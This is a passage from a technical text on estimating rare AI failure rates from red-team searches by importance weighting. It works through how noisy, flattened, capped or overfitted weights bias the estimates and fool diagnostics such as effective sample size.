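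Suppose each estimated weight equals the true weight times a random factor e^z, drawn independently for each case. If z is normal with mean −σ²/2 and variance σ², the factor averages 1, so the ordinary estimate stays unbiased. The errors multiply the average squared weight by the average of e^(2z), which is e^(σ²). They therefore multiply the population ESS by e^(−σ²), which reduces it to 37% of its former value when σ is 1.

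Tran, Scharth and colleagues (2013), in *Importance Sampling Squared for Bayesian Inference and Model Choice with Estimated Likelihoods*, proved that this loss of precision is real. They studied models whose likelihood (the probability of the data for given parameters) has no usable formula, so they computed the weights from an unbiased simulation estimate of it. If the noise in that estimate is lognormal with constant σ², the large-sample variance of the self-normalised estimate is exactly e^(σ²) times its value with exact weights, whatever the quantity of interest. ESS falls by the same factor, so it correctly reflects the lost precision. More simulation per weight reduces σ² but leaves less computing time for new draws. When simulation takes up all the computing time, Tran and colleagues find that σ² = 1 is the best compromise.

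The failure-specific ESS falls by the same factor. In case B with σ = 1, it drops from 228 to 84 per 1,000 draws, and the relative standard error of the ordinary estimate rises from 5.8% to 10.5%.

Noise also thickens the tail. The log weights in case B have a standard deviation of 3, and independent noise raises it to √(9 + σ²). For σ = 1 and 1,000 draws, the local tail shape at the cutoff rises from 1.42 to 1.51. The effect is larger when the true weights vary less. If the search drew directly from deployment, every true weight would be 1. Noise with σ = 2 would then reduce the ESS to 1.8% of the draws and produce a local shape of 0.86, above the limit of 0.67. Both warnings would be correct, because the self-normalised estimate would need about 55 times as many draws to regain its precision.

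These results require the noise in each weight to average out. Testers might instead estimate q(x), the probability that an attack program ends with prompt x, by simulating some of the exchanges that could lead to it. Because the weight divides by q, even an unbiased estimate of q gives a biased weight. With the same lognormal noise, the weights are e^(σ²) times too large on average, so at σ = 1 the ordinary estimate is on average 2.7 times too high. Normalising removes this bias if σ is the same for every prompt.

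A fitted weight model rarely makes independent errors, because it treats similar cases alike. Suppose the model in case A makes one random error per prompt type, again with σ = 1. The ordinary estimate then has a standard error of about 0.0029, as large as the failure rate, and more search draws do not reduce it. The ESS would usually stay between 10% and 20% of the draws, close to the 12.3% that the true weights give.

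### Flattened weights

Regularisation keeps a fitted model simple by penalising extreme outputs, so too much of it pulls the weights towards one another. A simple way to represent this in case B is to raise every true weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1/3 reduces the standard deviation of the log weights from 3 to 1. It also changes the pseudo-target, the distribution to which the weights actually reweight the sample, from N(0,1) to N(2,1).

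| Power | Pseudo-target | ESS as share of draws | Local tail shape | Failure-specific ESS | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true weights) | N(0,1) | 0.012% | 1.42 | 228 | 0.00135 |
| 2/3 | N(1,1) | 1.8% | 0.86 | 299 | 0.023 |
| 1/2 | N(1.5,1) | 10.5% | 0.58 | 348 | 0.067 |
| 1/3 | N(2,1) | 37% | 0.30 | 407 | 0.159 |
| 0 (equal weights) | N(3,1) | 100% | none | 500 | 0.5 |

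These are large-sample values from the formulas for case B, except that the tail shape and the failure-specific ESS are for 1,000 draws. The estimates are self-normalised. With each row, every diagnostic improves but the estimate gets worse. At a power of 2/3, the weights meet the rule that ESS should be at least 1% of the draws, but the estimate is 17 times too high. At 1/2, they also pass the tail-shape test. At 1/3, the estimate is about 118 times the true rate.

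The failure-specific diagnostics do not help. At a power of 1/3, the failure-specific ESS is 407, above the 228 for the true weights. The weights on failures are bounded, and their local tail shape at the cutoff is about −0.8, compared with −0.3 for the true weights. A tester with 1,000 draws would report a failure rate of 0.159, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.138 to 0.179.

ESS and k̂ cannot distinguish these weights from harmless ones. If a search draws directly from deployment and its weights have independent noise with σ = 1, the log weights are also normal with a standard deviation of 1. The ESS is again 37% and the local tail shape is again 0.30, but the estimate from this search is unbiased.

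*KMM-CP* tried equal weights, the last row of the table, in an experiment on prediction sets for molecules that differed structurally from those used for calibration. Equal weights have the highest possible ESS, which was 1,090 for Tox21, a toxicity dataset. Yet with equal weights, the share of sets containing the right answer was off by 0.409 on average, compared with 0.053 for weights from kernel mean matching. Unequal weights were not always better. On a dataset of molecules tested against HIV, the average error was 0.297 with weights from a logistic classifier and 0.185 with equal weights.

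The same paper proves an error bound with two terms, one for the mismatch between the reweighted sample and the target, and one proportional to 1/√ESS. The sum of the measured mismatch and 1/√ESS ranked the methods in nearly the same order as their actual errors. But the bound itself is too loose for rare failures. With an ESS of 1,000 and 95% confidence, its second term alone is about 0.2, far larger than the failure rate of 0.0029 in case A.

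Some methods flatten the weights deliberately. To stabilise the training of generative models, where some bias may be worth accepting for lower variance, *On importance-weighted autoencoders* (2019) proposes raising the weights to the largest power, up to 1, that keeps the ESS above a chosen share of the draws. In case B, requiring an ESS of 10% would give a power of about 0.51 and an estimated failure rate 48 times too high. This method can make any weights pass an ESS threshold, so passing is no longer evidence that the weights are good.

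*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives a reason to penalise the average squared weight directly: it limits the variance of the weighted average and determines the ESS in large samples. The paper combines this penalty with the requirement that the weights reproduce chosen averages of the target. Without enough such requirements, even a small penalty can ruin the estimate of a rare failure rate. Suppose a very flexible model fits the true weights by least squares, with a penalty of λ times the average squared weight, and keeps the average weight at 1. The solution is

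ŵ(x) = (w(x) + λ)/(1 + λ).

The pseudo-target is then a mixture of one part deployment and λ parts search. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 in case A, the estimate is (0.0029 + 0.1 × 0.123)/1.1 = 0.0138, nearly five times the true rate, but the ESS rises only from 12.3% to 14.5% of the draws. In case B, the estimate is 35 times too high, and the ESS stays below 0.02%.

The strength of regularisation can matter more than other features of the weight model. *Estimating Racial Disparities in Emergency General Surgery* (2022) tested balancing weights in a simulation with poor overlap between two groups of patients. Weights that could extrapolate removed all of the measured imbalance, and weights restricted from extrapolating removed 80% of it. But the strength of regularisation affected the trade-off between bias and variance much more than this restriction did.

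Flattening usually overstates the failure rate, because the search contains more failures than deployment does. It can also understate failures among cases the search undersampled. Raising the weights in case A to the power 1/3 reduces routine prompts from 90% of the pseudo-target to 37%. A type of failure that occurred only on routine prompts would then appear less than half as common as it is.

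### Built-in upper limits

Some weight models limit how large a weight can be. If no weight exceeds B times the average weight w̄, then

Σᵢ wᵢ² ≤ B · w̄ · Σᵢ wᵢ = B(Σᵢ wᵢ)²/n,

so the ESS is at least n/B. This holds for any data and any true weights. With B = 30, the ESS cannot fall below 3.3% of the draws, and the 1% rule can never reject the estimate.

Kernel mean matching, which chooses weights to balance the features implied by a kernel, includes such a limit by design. *KMM-CP* sets the limit to 30 for every dataset and keeps the average weight close to 1. The limit is harmless in case A, where the largest true weight is 9. In case B, the true weights exceed 30 wherever x is below about 0.37, a region that contains 64% of deployment but only 0.42% of the search. Weights of at most 30 can give that region no more than 0.0042 × 30, or about 13%, of the reweighted sample, so more than half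 of deployment's probability must be assigned to other values of x. The estimate may be too low if this probability goes to other non-failing cases, or too high if some of it goes to failures. The guaranteed ESS is the same either way.

The upper limit also reduces k̂, because large weights bunch together just below it. If more weights are at the limit than are used to fit the tail, k̂ is undefined, as it was for the routine prompts in case A.

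Accuracy guarantees for kernel mean matching depend on the limit, B, being high enough. Adil and Błasiok (2025) explain in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* that the standard analysis assumes the true ratio is at most B everywhere. They prove that a weaker condition is enough for ratios of separately fitted densities. For an error of order ε, the true ratio can exceed B/4 on at most a share ε of the target. Their method discards draws whose estimated ratio is above B.

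This condition is still very hard to meet when failures are rare. In case B, setting ε to one tenth of the true rate requires a B of about 20 million. The number of draws the guarantee requires grows as B²/ε², which is about 10²² here, ignoring constant factors.

Transforming the ratio can also impose a limit. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) evaluates generative models by comparing real and generated data using 2w/(w + 1), which never exceeds 2 and is easier to learn when the two distributions barely overlap. The paper does not use this quantity to weight samples. A tester who did so in case B would get an ESS of about 20% of the draws and a self-normalised estimate of 0.0136, ten times the true rate. The failures would keep almost exactly their correct weights relative to one another, but the bulk of deployment would lose most of its weight.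 Converting the ratio back to w removes both the limit and this bias.

Counting the cases at the limit shows how much the limit matters. For medical studies that weight patients by their estimated probability of treatment, *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) recommends reporting the share of patients whose probability falls outside the permitted range. In *Generative Flows for Potential Outcomes and Counterfactuals* (2025), that share was 37% on one dataset, where the permitted range was 0.01 to 0.99. After weighting, the treated and untreated groups still differed by more than one standard deviation on at least one variable.

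In a failure search, testers should use the deployment log to count cases whose true weights exceed the limit. If case B has a limit of 30, 64% of logged cases have true weights above it, but only about 4 of 1,000 search draws do, so a count of search draws would make the share seem negligible.

### Nearly separable samples

Small errors in η, the predicted probability that a case came from deployment, matter in case A, but they matter far more when a classifier can separate the two samples almost perfectly. With samples of equal size, a small error in η changes the weight w by about (1 + w)² times that error.

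*KMM-CP* includes a proposition based on this sensitivity. Suppose the correct probability is 1 − δ and the classifier outputs 1 − δ². Its error is less than δ, but the weight is about 1/δ² instead of about 1/δ. For δ = 0.01, an error of 0.0099 in the probability raises the weight from 99 to 9,999.

If this happens to one non-failing draw in a search of 1,000 draws, and the other weights average about 1, that draw gets 92% of the total weight. The ESS falls to about 1.2 and the self-normalised estimate to about a tenth of its correct value. An ESS this low is a clear warning, and such an isolated spike should also tend to raise k̂.

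The proposition concerns the largest weights, but in a failure search the failures have the smallest weights. An error in the classifier's probability changes a small weight by only a small amount, but that amount can be large relative to the correct weight. In case B, the correct η is 0.011 at the failure threshold and lower beyond it. If the classifier's output is 0.005 too high on every failing case, the ordinary estimate rises from 0.00135 to about 0.0039, almost three times the true rate, while the ESS hardly changes. Similarly, the tripled hostile weight in case A corresponds to a classifier output of 0.048 instead of 0.016.

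Even a classifier of exactly the right form can have this problem. Suppose a tester in case B fits a logistic regression to 1,000 cases from each side, separate from the draws to be weighted. Standard large-sample theory gives the fitted slope a standard error of about 0.15. A slope error of that size shifts nearly all the failures' weights in the same direction and changes the ordinary estimate by about 29%. The standard error implied by the failure-specific ESS would be only 5.8%, because the ESS doesn't account for errors in the weights.

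Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this kind of gap between two distributions a density chasm. When there is such a gap, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still give a poor estimate of the density ratio. In their experiments, the problem appeared when the KL divergence from one distribution to the other exceeded about 20 nats (units of the natural logarithm). The divergence in case B is 4.5 nats.

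They demonstrated the cause with a very narrow normal distribution inside a wide one. The classifier had the correct form and a single unknown parameter, which a grid search could find easily. With 10,000 samples, the fitted parameter was still far from correct. The error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially, so the cause was too few informative samples. The divergence in this example works out at about 13 nats, which suggests 20 nats is not a safe limit.

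Their remedy, telescoping, builds a series of intermediate datasets between the two samples. A classifier estimates the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and the product of these ratios is the weight. For numerical data, each intermediate case is a weighted combination of one case from each sample. For discrete data, it takes some components from one case and the rest from the other. In the narrow-distribution example, telescoping with 100 samples was more accurate than a single classifier with 100,000. It also remained accurate in a 320-dimensional problem with a divergence of 80 nats, where a single classifier was severely inaccurate above 20 nats.

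Rhodes and colleagues ran their tests on images and normal distributions, not prompts. Errors can also accumulate when the ratios are multiplied. If each of ten ratios is 10% too high for the failing cases, the weights for those cases are 2.6 times too large. The diagnostics are no better at detecting this error than the same error from a single classifier.

Later papers propose other ways to estimate the ratio when the two distributions are far apart. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) uses multinomial logistic regression, in which one classifier distinguishes several distributions. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) follows a continuous path between the two distributions instead of a few separate steps. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) aims to keep the accuracy of such paths with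 the lower computation of direct methods, but it still describes the density chasm as a central challenge.

Existing theory does little to show that classifier weights are reliable for rare failures. Adil and Błasiok prove that logistic regression can give accurate weighted averages when both distributions belong to the same exponential family, a class that includes the normal distributions. Their guarantee requires a number of samples that grows as ε⁻⁸, where ε is the allowed error. For an error of 0.001, a third of the failure rate in case A, that factor alone is 10²⁴. As with many such guarantees, far fewer samples may be enough in practice.

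A plot of the log weights can reveal near-separation more directly than ESS. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) recommends comparing histograms of the log weights in the two samples, because the log ratios become extreme when the distributions share little support. In case B, the true log weights centre on 4.5 in the deployment log and −4.5 in the search, each with a standard deviation of 3. A wide gap between the histograms would mean that the classifier has almost no data for estimating the size of the weights.

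Very unequal sample sizes also make classifier weights less stable, and a deployment log may be far larger than a search. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) describes the resulting weights as spiky and proposes training many classifiers on resampled data, averaging the logarithms of their weights, and limiting the result to a range of quantiles. Averaging reduces noise, but the quantile range puts an upper limit on the weights, with the consequences described above.

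### Fitting and weighting the same cases

A flexible weight model can memorise the cases it was fitted to. *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) found serious overfitting when neural networks learned density ratios by least squares, and suggested a cause that it calls train-loss hacking. *Alpha-divergence loss function for neural density ratio estimation* (2024) explains the mechanism with a loss that, in the present setting, is

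−2 × (average ŵ over the deployment cases) + (average ŵ² over the search cases).

A flexible network can make ŵ arbitrarily large at the deployment cases while keeping it near zero at the search cases. The loss then falls without limit, although the ratio has become meaningless. Capping the network's output does not solve this. The 2020 paper reports that the ratio then tends towards the cap at the deployment cases.

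This process lowers the weights of the search cases, which are the weights the estimate uses. As an extreme example, suppose a classifier has memorised both samples and gives every search case a probability of 0.02 of coming from deployment. Every weight is then 0.0204, so the ESS is 100% of the draws and the tail-shape test has no tail to fit. The self-normalised estimate equals the share of failures in the search, which is 0.123 in case A and 0.5 in case B.

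The average weight does reveal the problem in this example, since it is 0.02 when it should be about 1. Rescaling the weights to average 1 before checking them removes that evidence.

Overfitting can also cause false alarms. *Three Routes to One Answer* warns that an overfitted model of treatment probabilities can make two groups appear to overlap poorly when they do not. Whether ESS is too high or too low therefore depends on the model and which cases it has memorised. The experiments on train-loss hacking examined the learned ratio rather than the diagnostics, so the effects on the diagnostics described here are derivations.

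Cross-fitting avoids weighting a case with a model that was trained on it. Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, set out a version that applies here with few changes:

1. Divide the search cases and the deployment log into the same number of parts, say five.
2. Leave out one part of each, and train the classifier on the rest.
3. Use that classifier to weight the search cases in the part left out.
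4. Repeat until every search case has a weight, then compute the estimate and the diagnostics from all of them.

With cross-fitting, the diagnostics can detect some of the overfitting. Given 1,000 search cases, each classifier learns from 800 and weights the other 200, so a classifier that memorises its training cases can no longer give them uniformly low weights. Its outputs on new cases are erratic, which makes the weights noisier, lowers the ESS and tends to raise k̂.

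The parts must not share near-copies, so all the prompts from one red-team campaign should stay together. If a red team tries forty variants of one prompt, random division puts some in each part, and the classifier can recognise variants that are supposed to be new to it. The resampling method in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* has a similar weakness, because it applies each classifier to the full original pool. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original cases, so most of the classifiers that contribute to a case's weight were usually trained on that case. Averaging only over the classifiers that were not trained on it would avoid this.

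Cross-fitting is not possible with every weight model. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* points out that several balancing methods compute weights only for the cases in the sample, without learning a function that could be applied to new ones. Standard kernel mean matching works this way. Cross-fitting is also not always an improvement. Pournaderi's and Hirano and colleagues' results showed that reusing the same cases can reduce the variance when the model is simple and correctly specified. The argument for cross-fitting is strongest for neural networks and other flexible models.

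Shi, Liu and Zhou also combine the weights with an outcome model m(x), which for a failure search would predict the chance of failure on case x. The estimate is the average of m over the deployment log plus the weighted average of f − m over the search. If both models are fitted on other data, its bias is

Σₓ q(x) (w(x) − ŵ(x)) (m(x) − f(x)),

where f(x) is the true chance of failure. Each error is multiplied by the other, so the bias is small if either model is accurate wherever the other is not. In case A, suppose the hostile weight is 0.05 instead of 0.0167, and the outcome model predicts a failure rate of 0.18 on hostile prompts instead of 0.2. If both models are otherwise correct, the estimate is 0.0033. The weights alone gave 0.0069, and the true rate is 0.0029.

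This correction needs an outcome model that is accurate where the weights are wrong. The inference results also assume that the true weights are bounded, but in case B they are unbounded. Cross-fitting alone does not remove flattening or the effect of an upper limit, because the classifier or network trained for each part has the same penalty and limit.

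## Truncating large weights

If a few weights dominate the total, a tester can truncate the weights by replacing every weight above a limit τ with τ. This usually makes an estimate more stable but also biases it, and in a failure search the bias can go in either direction.

### The square-root rule

*Truncated Importance Sampling* (Ionides, 2008) recommends capping weights at √n for n draws, or about 31.6 for 1,000 draws. This cap assumes true weights, which average 1. If the weights are known only up to a constant factor, the cap is √n times the average weight in the sample.

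With this cap, the estimate converges to the right value even if the raw weights have infinite variance. The cap rises with n, so the part of the failure rate that it removes shrinks to nothing. The variance also goes to zero. A capped weight is at most τ and at most w, so its square is at most τw, and the variance of the ordinary estimate is at most

(τ/n) E_q[w f²] ≤ τμ/n = μ/√n.

This guarantee is weak for rare failures. In case A, with 1,000 draws, it allows a standard error of 0.0096, more than three times the failure rate. Guaranteeing a standard error of 10% of the failure rate would take about 1.2 billion draws, while direct sampling from deployment needs about 34,000. The actual standard error in case A with 1,000 draws is much smaller, 19% of the failure rate, but the cap doesn't contribute to this because no true weight exceeds 9.

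Heavier tails need a higher cap because the bias from cutting them outweighs the reduction in variance. When the tail shape k is between 1/2 and 1, Ionides's calculations give a best cap that grows as n^k, roughly the level at which Pareto smoothing also limits the weights. At k = 0.7, halving the error takes about 10 times as many draws with the best cap and about 25 times as many with the √n cap. Ionides still prefers √n as a general choice because it keeps the usual rate of convergence whenever the variance is finite. In his tests with a normal target and a narrower normal search, the √n cap came close to the lowest mean squared error achievable with any cap, while a cap of n^0.25 became too biased in large samples.

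These results assume exact weights. With estimated weights, the rising cap eventually has no effect, and the estimate converges to the same wrong value as without a cap.

### How much a cap can remove

For a fixed cap, the bias of the ordinary estimate is

E_q[min(w, τ) f] − μ = −Σ (p(x) − τq(x)) f(x),

where the sum covers only cases with w(x) above τ. Each term in the sum lies between 0 and p(x). The cap can therefore only lower the ordinary estimate, and by no more than the deployment probability of cases whose true weight is above the cap. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) gives a similar bound for medical trials, based on the average of the weights that fall outside the limits.

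Testers who can compute true weights can estimate that probability as the share of logged deployment prompts whose weights are above the cap. If none of N independent prompts has a weight above the cap, the 95% upper limit on the share is about 3/N. Testers would need about 10,000 logged prompts to show that a cap removes no more than a tenth of case A's failure rate.

This bound is far too cautious in case B, where 64% of deployment has a weight above 31.6 but none of those cases fail, so the cap removes nothing from the ordinary estimate. The bound can be nearly exact when failures occur in everyday use. Suppose one kind of everyday request makes up 2% of deployment and always causes a failure, but the search sends it only once in 10,000 attempts. Its true weight is 200, the bound is 0.02, and the cap lowers the expected estimate by 0.017.

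If only ŵ is available, the log no longer gives this bound, because a poor weight model may put too few logged prompts above the cap. If it gives the everyday request a weight of 20 instead of 200, no logged request of this kind has a weight above the cap, so the calculated loss is zero even though the estimate counts only a tenth of those failures. In case B, raising the true weights to the power 1/3 and rescaling them to average 1 reduces the share of deployment above the cap from 64% to 17%.

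Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, use a tighter bound, the total weight that the cap removes:

Δ = E_q[(w − τ)⁺] = 1 − E_q[min(w, τ)],

where (w − τ)⁺ is the excess above the cap, or zero if there is none. They estimate Δ as 1 minus the average capped ŵ. This works if ŵ is close to the capped true weight, but the flattened weights in case B show what happens otherwise. Their estimated Δ is below 0.0004 in large samples, while the failure-rate estimate is 118 times too high.

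### The direction of the bias

A cap can raise the self-normalised estimate because it also reduces the denominator. In large samples, the estimate becomes (μ − a)/(1 − Δ), where a is the amount the cap removes from the failures. The estimate rises if the cap removes a smaller share of the failures' weight than of the whole sample's weight.

In case B, a cap of 31.6 leaves the failures' weights unchanged, since they never exceed 0.011, but lowers the average weight from 1 to about 0.49. The ordinary estimate therefore stays at 0.00135, while the self-normalised estimate, which divides by the average weight, roughly doubles to 0.0028. The self-normalised estimate's standard error is only about 19% of its value, so a tester would report a 95% interval of roughly 0.0017 to 0.0038, which excludes the true rate. Ionides recommends capping the weights in both the numerator and the denominator.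 Leaving the denominator uncapped here would avoid the bias but bring back the noise that made the estimate useless.

The everyday request shows the opposite bias. About one in ten searches of 1,000 attempts finds this failure. When a search finds it once, the failure adds 200/1,000 = 0.2 to the ordinary estimate, ten times its true contribution of 0.02. With the cap, it adds only 0.032, which is closer to the truth for that search. Averaged over all searches, however, the capped contribution is 0.003, less than a sixth of the true contribution.

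The cap lowers mean squared error, reducing the typical error from 0.063 to 0.0196, but most of that improvement comes from nearly ignoring the failure. Always reporting zero for this failure would give an error of 0.02, which is almost the same. Both estimates are too low, which is the wrong direction for a safety evaluation.

### Quantile clipping

Some analysts cap a fixed share of the weights instead of choosing a limit in advance. The blog post *Tail stabilization of importance sampling etimators* (2022) analyses a version that lowers the M largest weights to the smallest of them. It proves that the estimator converges if M grows with the sample size n while M/n shrinks to zero. Capping a fixed percentage violates the second condition, so the bias can persist however large the sample is.

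Fixed percentages are common all the same. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* clips classifier weights at their 5th and 95th percentiles because the samples overlap poorly. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* clips at the 1st and 99th and describes the resulting bias as small. It is not small in case B:

| Cap in case B | Value of cap | Average capped weight | ESS per 1,000 draws | Ordinary estimate | Self-normalised estimate |
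|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 0.12 | 0.00135 | 0.00135 |
| √n | 31.6 | 0.49 | 33 | 0.00135 | 0.0028 |
| 99th percentile | 11.9 | 0.37 | 57 | 0.00135 | 0.0037 |
| 95th percentile | 1.54 | 0.16 | 157 | 0.00135 | 0.0082 |

These are large-sample values for true weights. The truncation in the two percentile rows also raises the smallest weights to the matching lower percentile, which makes almost no difference here.

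A lower limit can do much more harm when it comes from clipping a classifier's probabilities. *Debiased Machine Learning for Count Data* (2026), a study with medical data, restricts the probabilities from a logistic regression to between 0.01 and 0.99. With samples of equal size, this would keep every weight between about 0.01 and 99. Nearly all failures in case B have true weights below 0.01, so the lower limit would raise those weights, and the ordinary estimate would be 0.0051, almost four times the true rate. Testers who clip probabilities should therefore limit only the large weights.

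The same study shows that the effect of a cap depends on the weight model. The limits on its random forest's probabilities were much looser and changed none of them, yet the resulting weights were less extreme than those from the clipped logistic model. So when no cases are capped, the reason may be only that the model never produced large weights.

### Tuned caps

Ionides also describes how to choose the cap from the data. For each possible cap, he estimates the bias from the difference between the capped and uncapped estimates, combines it with the estimated variance, and picks the cap with the lowest estimated mean squared error. In his examples, this method performed about as well as the √n rule.

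This method can set the cap too low when the sample contains only one failure with a large weight. The formula squares the bias estimate and subtracts the estimate's sampling variance, and these two quantities are equal when only one failure is above the cap. The estimated bias is then zero, so the method keeps lowering the cap until it reaches other failures and starts truncating their weights. It would remove nearly all of the everyday failure's contribution.

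Orenstein (2018), in *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization*, instead picks the lowest cap for which the estimates at that cap and all higher caps agree within a set multiple of their standard errors. He proves that, with a stated probability, the error is at most about 4.25 times the smallest sum of bias and sampling error among the candidate caps.

In Orenstein's simulations, the method had lower errors than the leading alternatives, but its guarantee requires very large samples. The stated probability is below zero for 1,000 draws, and with ten candidate caps it becomes positive only above 250,000. The method also relies on the weights in the sample, so if a search misses the everyday failure, every cap gives the same estimate and the method finds no disagreement between them.

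### Plotting the estimate against the cap

A plot of the estimate at many caps is useful even if the tester reports the uncapped value. The plot needs only the existing weights and outcomes, so it requires no new runs of the system. Under Orenstein's criterion, a difference between the estimates at two caps matters if it is large compared with their standard errors. Ionides suggests looking for a better search distribution if the capped and uncapped estimates differ markedly.

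In case B, the curve for the ordinary estimate is flat at every cap above 0.011. In large samples, the self-normalised estimate falls from 0.010 at a cap of 1 to 0.0039 at 10 and 0.0021 at 100. In a search of 1,000 draws, the curve becomes flat at the largest weight, usually about 160, because higher caps change nothing. This happens whether or not the estimate is stable, so the relevant evidence is whether the curve was still moving just before that point.

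When a search finds the everyday failure, the ordinary estimate rises linearly with the cap until the cap reaches 200, which shows that the estimate depends on a single draw. Nine out of ten searches miss this failure, so it does not affect their curves.

Errors in the weight model can also leave the curve flat. If case A's hostile weight is three times too large, the ordinary estimate is 0.0069 at every cap above 0.3. With case B's flattened weights, the √n cap affects only about 4% of searches, and the estimate stays near 0.159. A flat curve therefore doesn't show whether ŵ is accurate, though a moving curve is still a reason to distrust the estimate.

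Testers should compute ESS and k̂ before capping the weights, because a cap guarantees a minimum ESS. In case B, the √n cap raises the population ESS from 0.12 to 33, which passes the 1% rule, but it also doubles the self-normalised estimate. Clipping 1,000 weights at the 95th percentile sets more than half of the 94 tail weights to the same value, so k̂ would reflect the clipping instead of the original tail.

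### Clipping while fitting the weights

Wang and Goel studied clipping for conformal prediction. Their method, clipped least-squares importance fitting, applies the cap during fitting by minimising the usual least-squares loss only over weight functions that never exceed the cap.

A version of their motivating example shows why this can work better than capping afterwards. Suppose a cluster of prompts makes up a little over 10% of deployment but only 0.01% of the search, and the weight model gives one weight to the cluster and another to everything else, with an average of 1. The true weights are about 1,000 and 0.9. A fitting sample of 1,000 search prompts will miss the cluster about 90% of the time, while a deployment sample of the same size will almost certainly include it. When the search sample misses the cluster, the least-squares loss keeps falling as the cluster's weight rises, so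 the fit gives the cluster the largest possible weight, 10,000, and everything else a weight of zero.

Capping the cluster's weight after fitting leaves all the other weights at zero. If the cap is inside the loss, raising the cluster's weight beyond the cap doesn't lower the loss, and the other prompts keep a weight of about 0.9, but the cluster is still underweighted.

Wang and Goel tested their method on 203,029 wildlife photographs from camera traps. The target data came from a different set of camera locations. The prediction sets were meant to contain the correct species 80% of the time. Over 30 trials, the clipped and unclipped weighted methods both averaged about 80%, and the clipped method varied less from trial to trial. With caps of 40 and 80, however, the sets contained the correct species significantly less than 80% of the time.

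They also used simulated normal distributions with 100 dimensions, 600 examples and shifts of up to 2 standard deviations. Higher caps made the results more variable, and a cap of 2.5 made the average coverage slightly worse. In another simulation with 200 dimensions, the highest cap gave the least accurate weights until the samples reached about 200 cases, and became competitive only at about 500. Penalizing higher caps with a fixed strength of 0.5 led to good choices of cap across the sample sizes tested.

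Clipping worked less well on crime data from 1,994 US communities. Wang and Goel created four shifts, each by splitting the communities by one racial group's share of the population. Clipping greatly reduced the variation for the shifts based on Hispanic and Asian population shares. For the shift based on Black population share, low caps gave far too little coverage, while high caps and unclipped weights did better. Wang and Goel suggest that their class of weight functions did not fit this shift.

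These experiments support moderate clipping when the aim is to cover 80% of cases, but they did not test rare failures. The accompanying theorem allows unbounded true weights, but by its explicit constants, reducing the average weight error to 0.001 with a cap of 31.6 would take more than 10²² search cases. Even in a favourable example from the paper, a rare failure needs a high cap. In that example, the weights have infinite variance and Δ is 1/(4τ), so a cap of 25 removes at most 0.01 from any estimate. Limiting the loss to a tenth of case A's failure rate would take a cap of about 860.

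Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, also apply the cap during estimation. They estimate a relative ratio such as 2w/(w + 1), then cap it and convert it back to w. The cap matters because the conversion magnifies small errors near the ratio's upper limit of 2. A relative ratio of 1.98 gives a weight of 99, while 1.99 gives 199. They prove that the estimated weights converge if the cap rises suitably with the sample size. The true weights may be unbounded, but they must have a finite moment of order greater than two, so their variance must be finite.

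### Unreliable weights or poor overlap

The main argument for capping estimated weights is that the largest are often the least reliable. Weights that divide by a simulated probability are too large on average, and *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) shows that the excess is greatest for rare cases. With M simulation runs, the relative excess is about (1 − P)/(MP), where P is the true probability. If an attack program produces a prompt once in 1,000 runs, a weight estimated from 10,000 runs is about 10% too large on average. With the same number of runs and a P of 0.1, the excess is below 0.1%. Ionides argues more broadly that truncation works because it avoids estimating what cannot be estimated well from the sample.

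But a large weight can also be correct. Suppose the everyday failure has an estimated weight of 200. If its true weight is 20, the cap removes most of the error, but if the estimate is correct, the cap hides a common failure that the search almost never samples. We cannot tell which is true from the search weights alone. Ionides warns that truncation will not fix a very poor search distribution.

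For the ordinary estimate, this argument is weaker in a failure search, where most failures have small weights. Capping does not correct errors in those weights. It changes the estimate only when a failure has a weight above the cap, and the change is always downward. A tester should therefore report the uncapped estimate first, with the capped one beside it, and individually examine any failure whose weight exceeds the cap.

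The tester can also drop the cases with extreme weights and report a failure rate for the remaining population. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* points out that this changes the quantity being estimated. The result can still be useful if the tester states which part of deployment it leaves out. In case B, a limit of 31.6 would leave out most of deployment.

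*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes thin overlap from missing support. Truncation lowers variance but adds some bias when the search reaches a region only rarely. The survey cites a proof by Mehrabi and Wager that a truncated estimator that also uses an outcome model can converge even when the squared weights have no finite average, though more slowly. If the search never reaches a region, there are no weights to cap, and the survey's remedies are to restrict the claim to the covered region or to report bounds.

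## Failures in regions the search did not sample

A cap changes only the weights of sampled cases. Some failures are missing from the sample because the search almost never samples the kind of case that causes them. A search has good coverage if it gives enough probability to every region where deployment failures occur.

### Zero probability and very small probability

If q is zero in a region where deployment failures occur, the ordinary estimate converges to a rate that excludes those failures. For example, a red team that writes only in English will never find a failure that needs a prompt in another language, however many attempts it makes.

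If q is tiny but above zero in a region, the ordinary estimate is still unbiased and converges to the true rate. But if each draw lands in that region with probability r, all n draws miss it with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−rn). A 95% chance of at least one visit therefore requires about 3/r draws, which is three billion when r is one in a billion.

Testers cannot use the sample to tell these two situations apart. If none of 1,000 draws falls in a region, r could be zero or anything up to about 0.003.

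### A second failure region in case B

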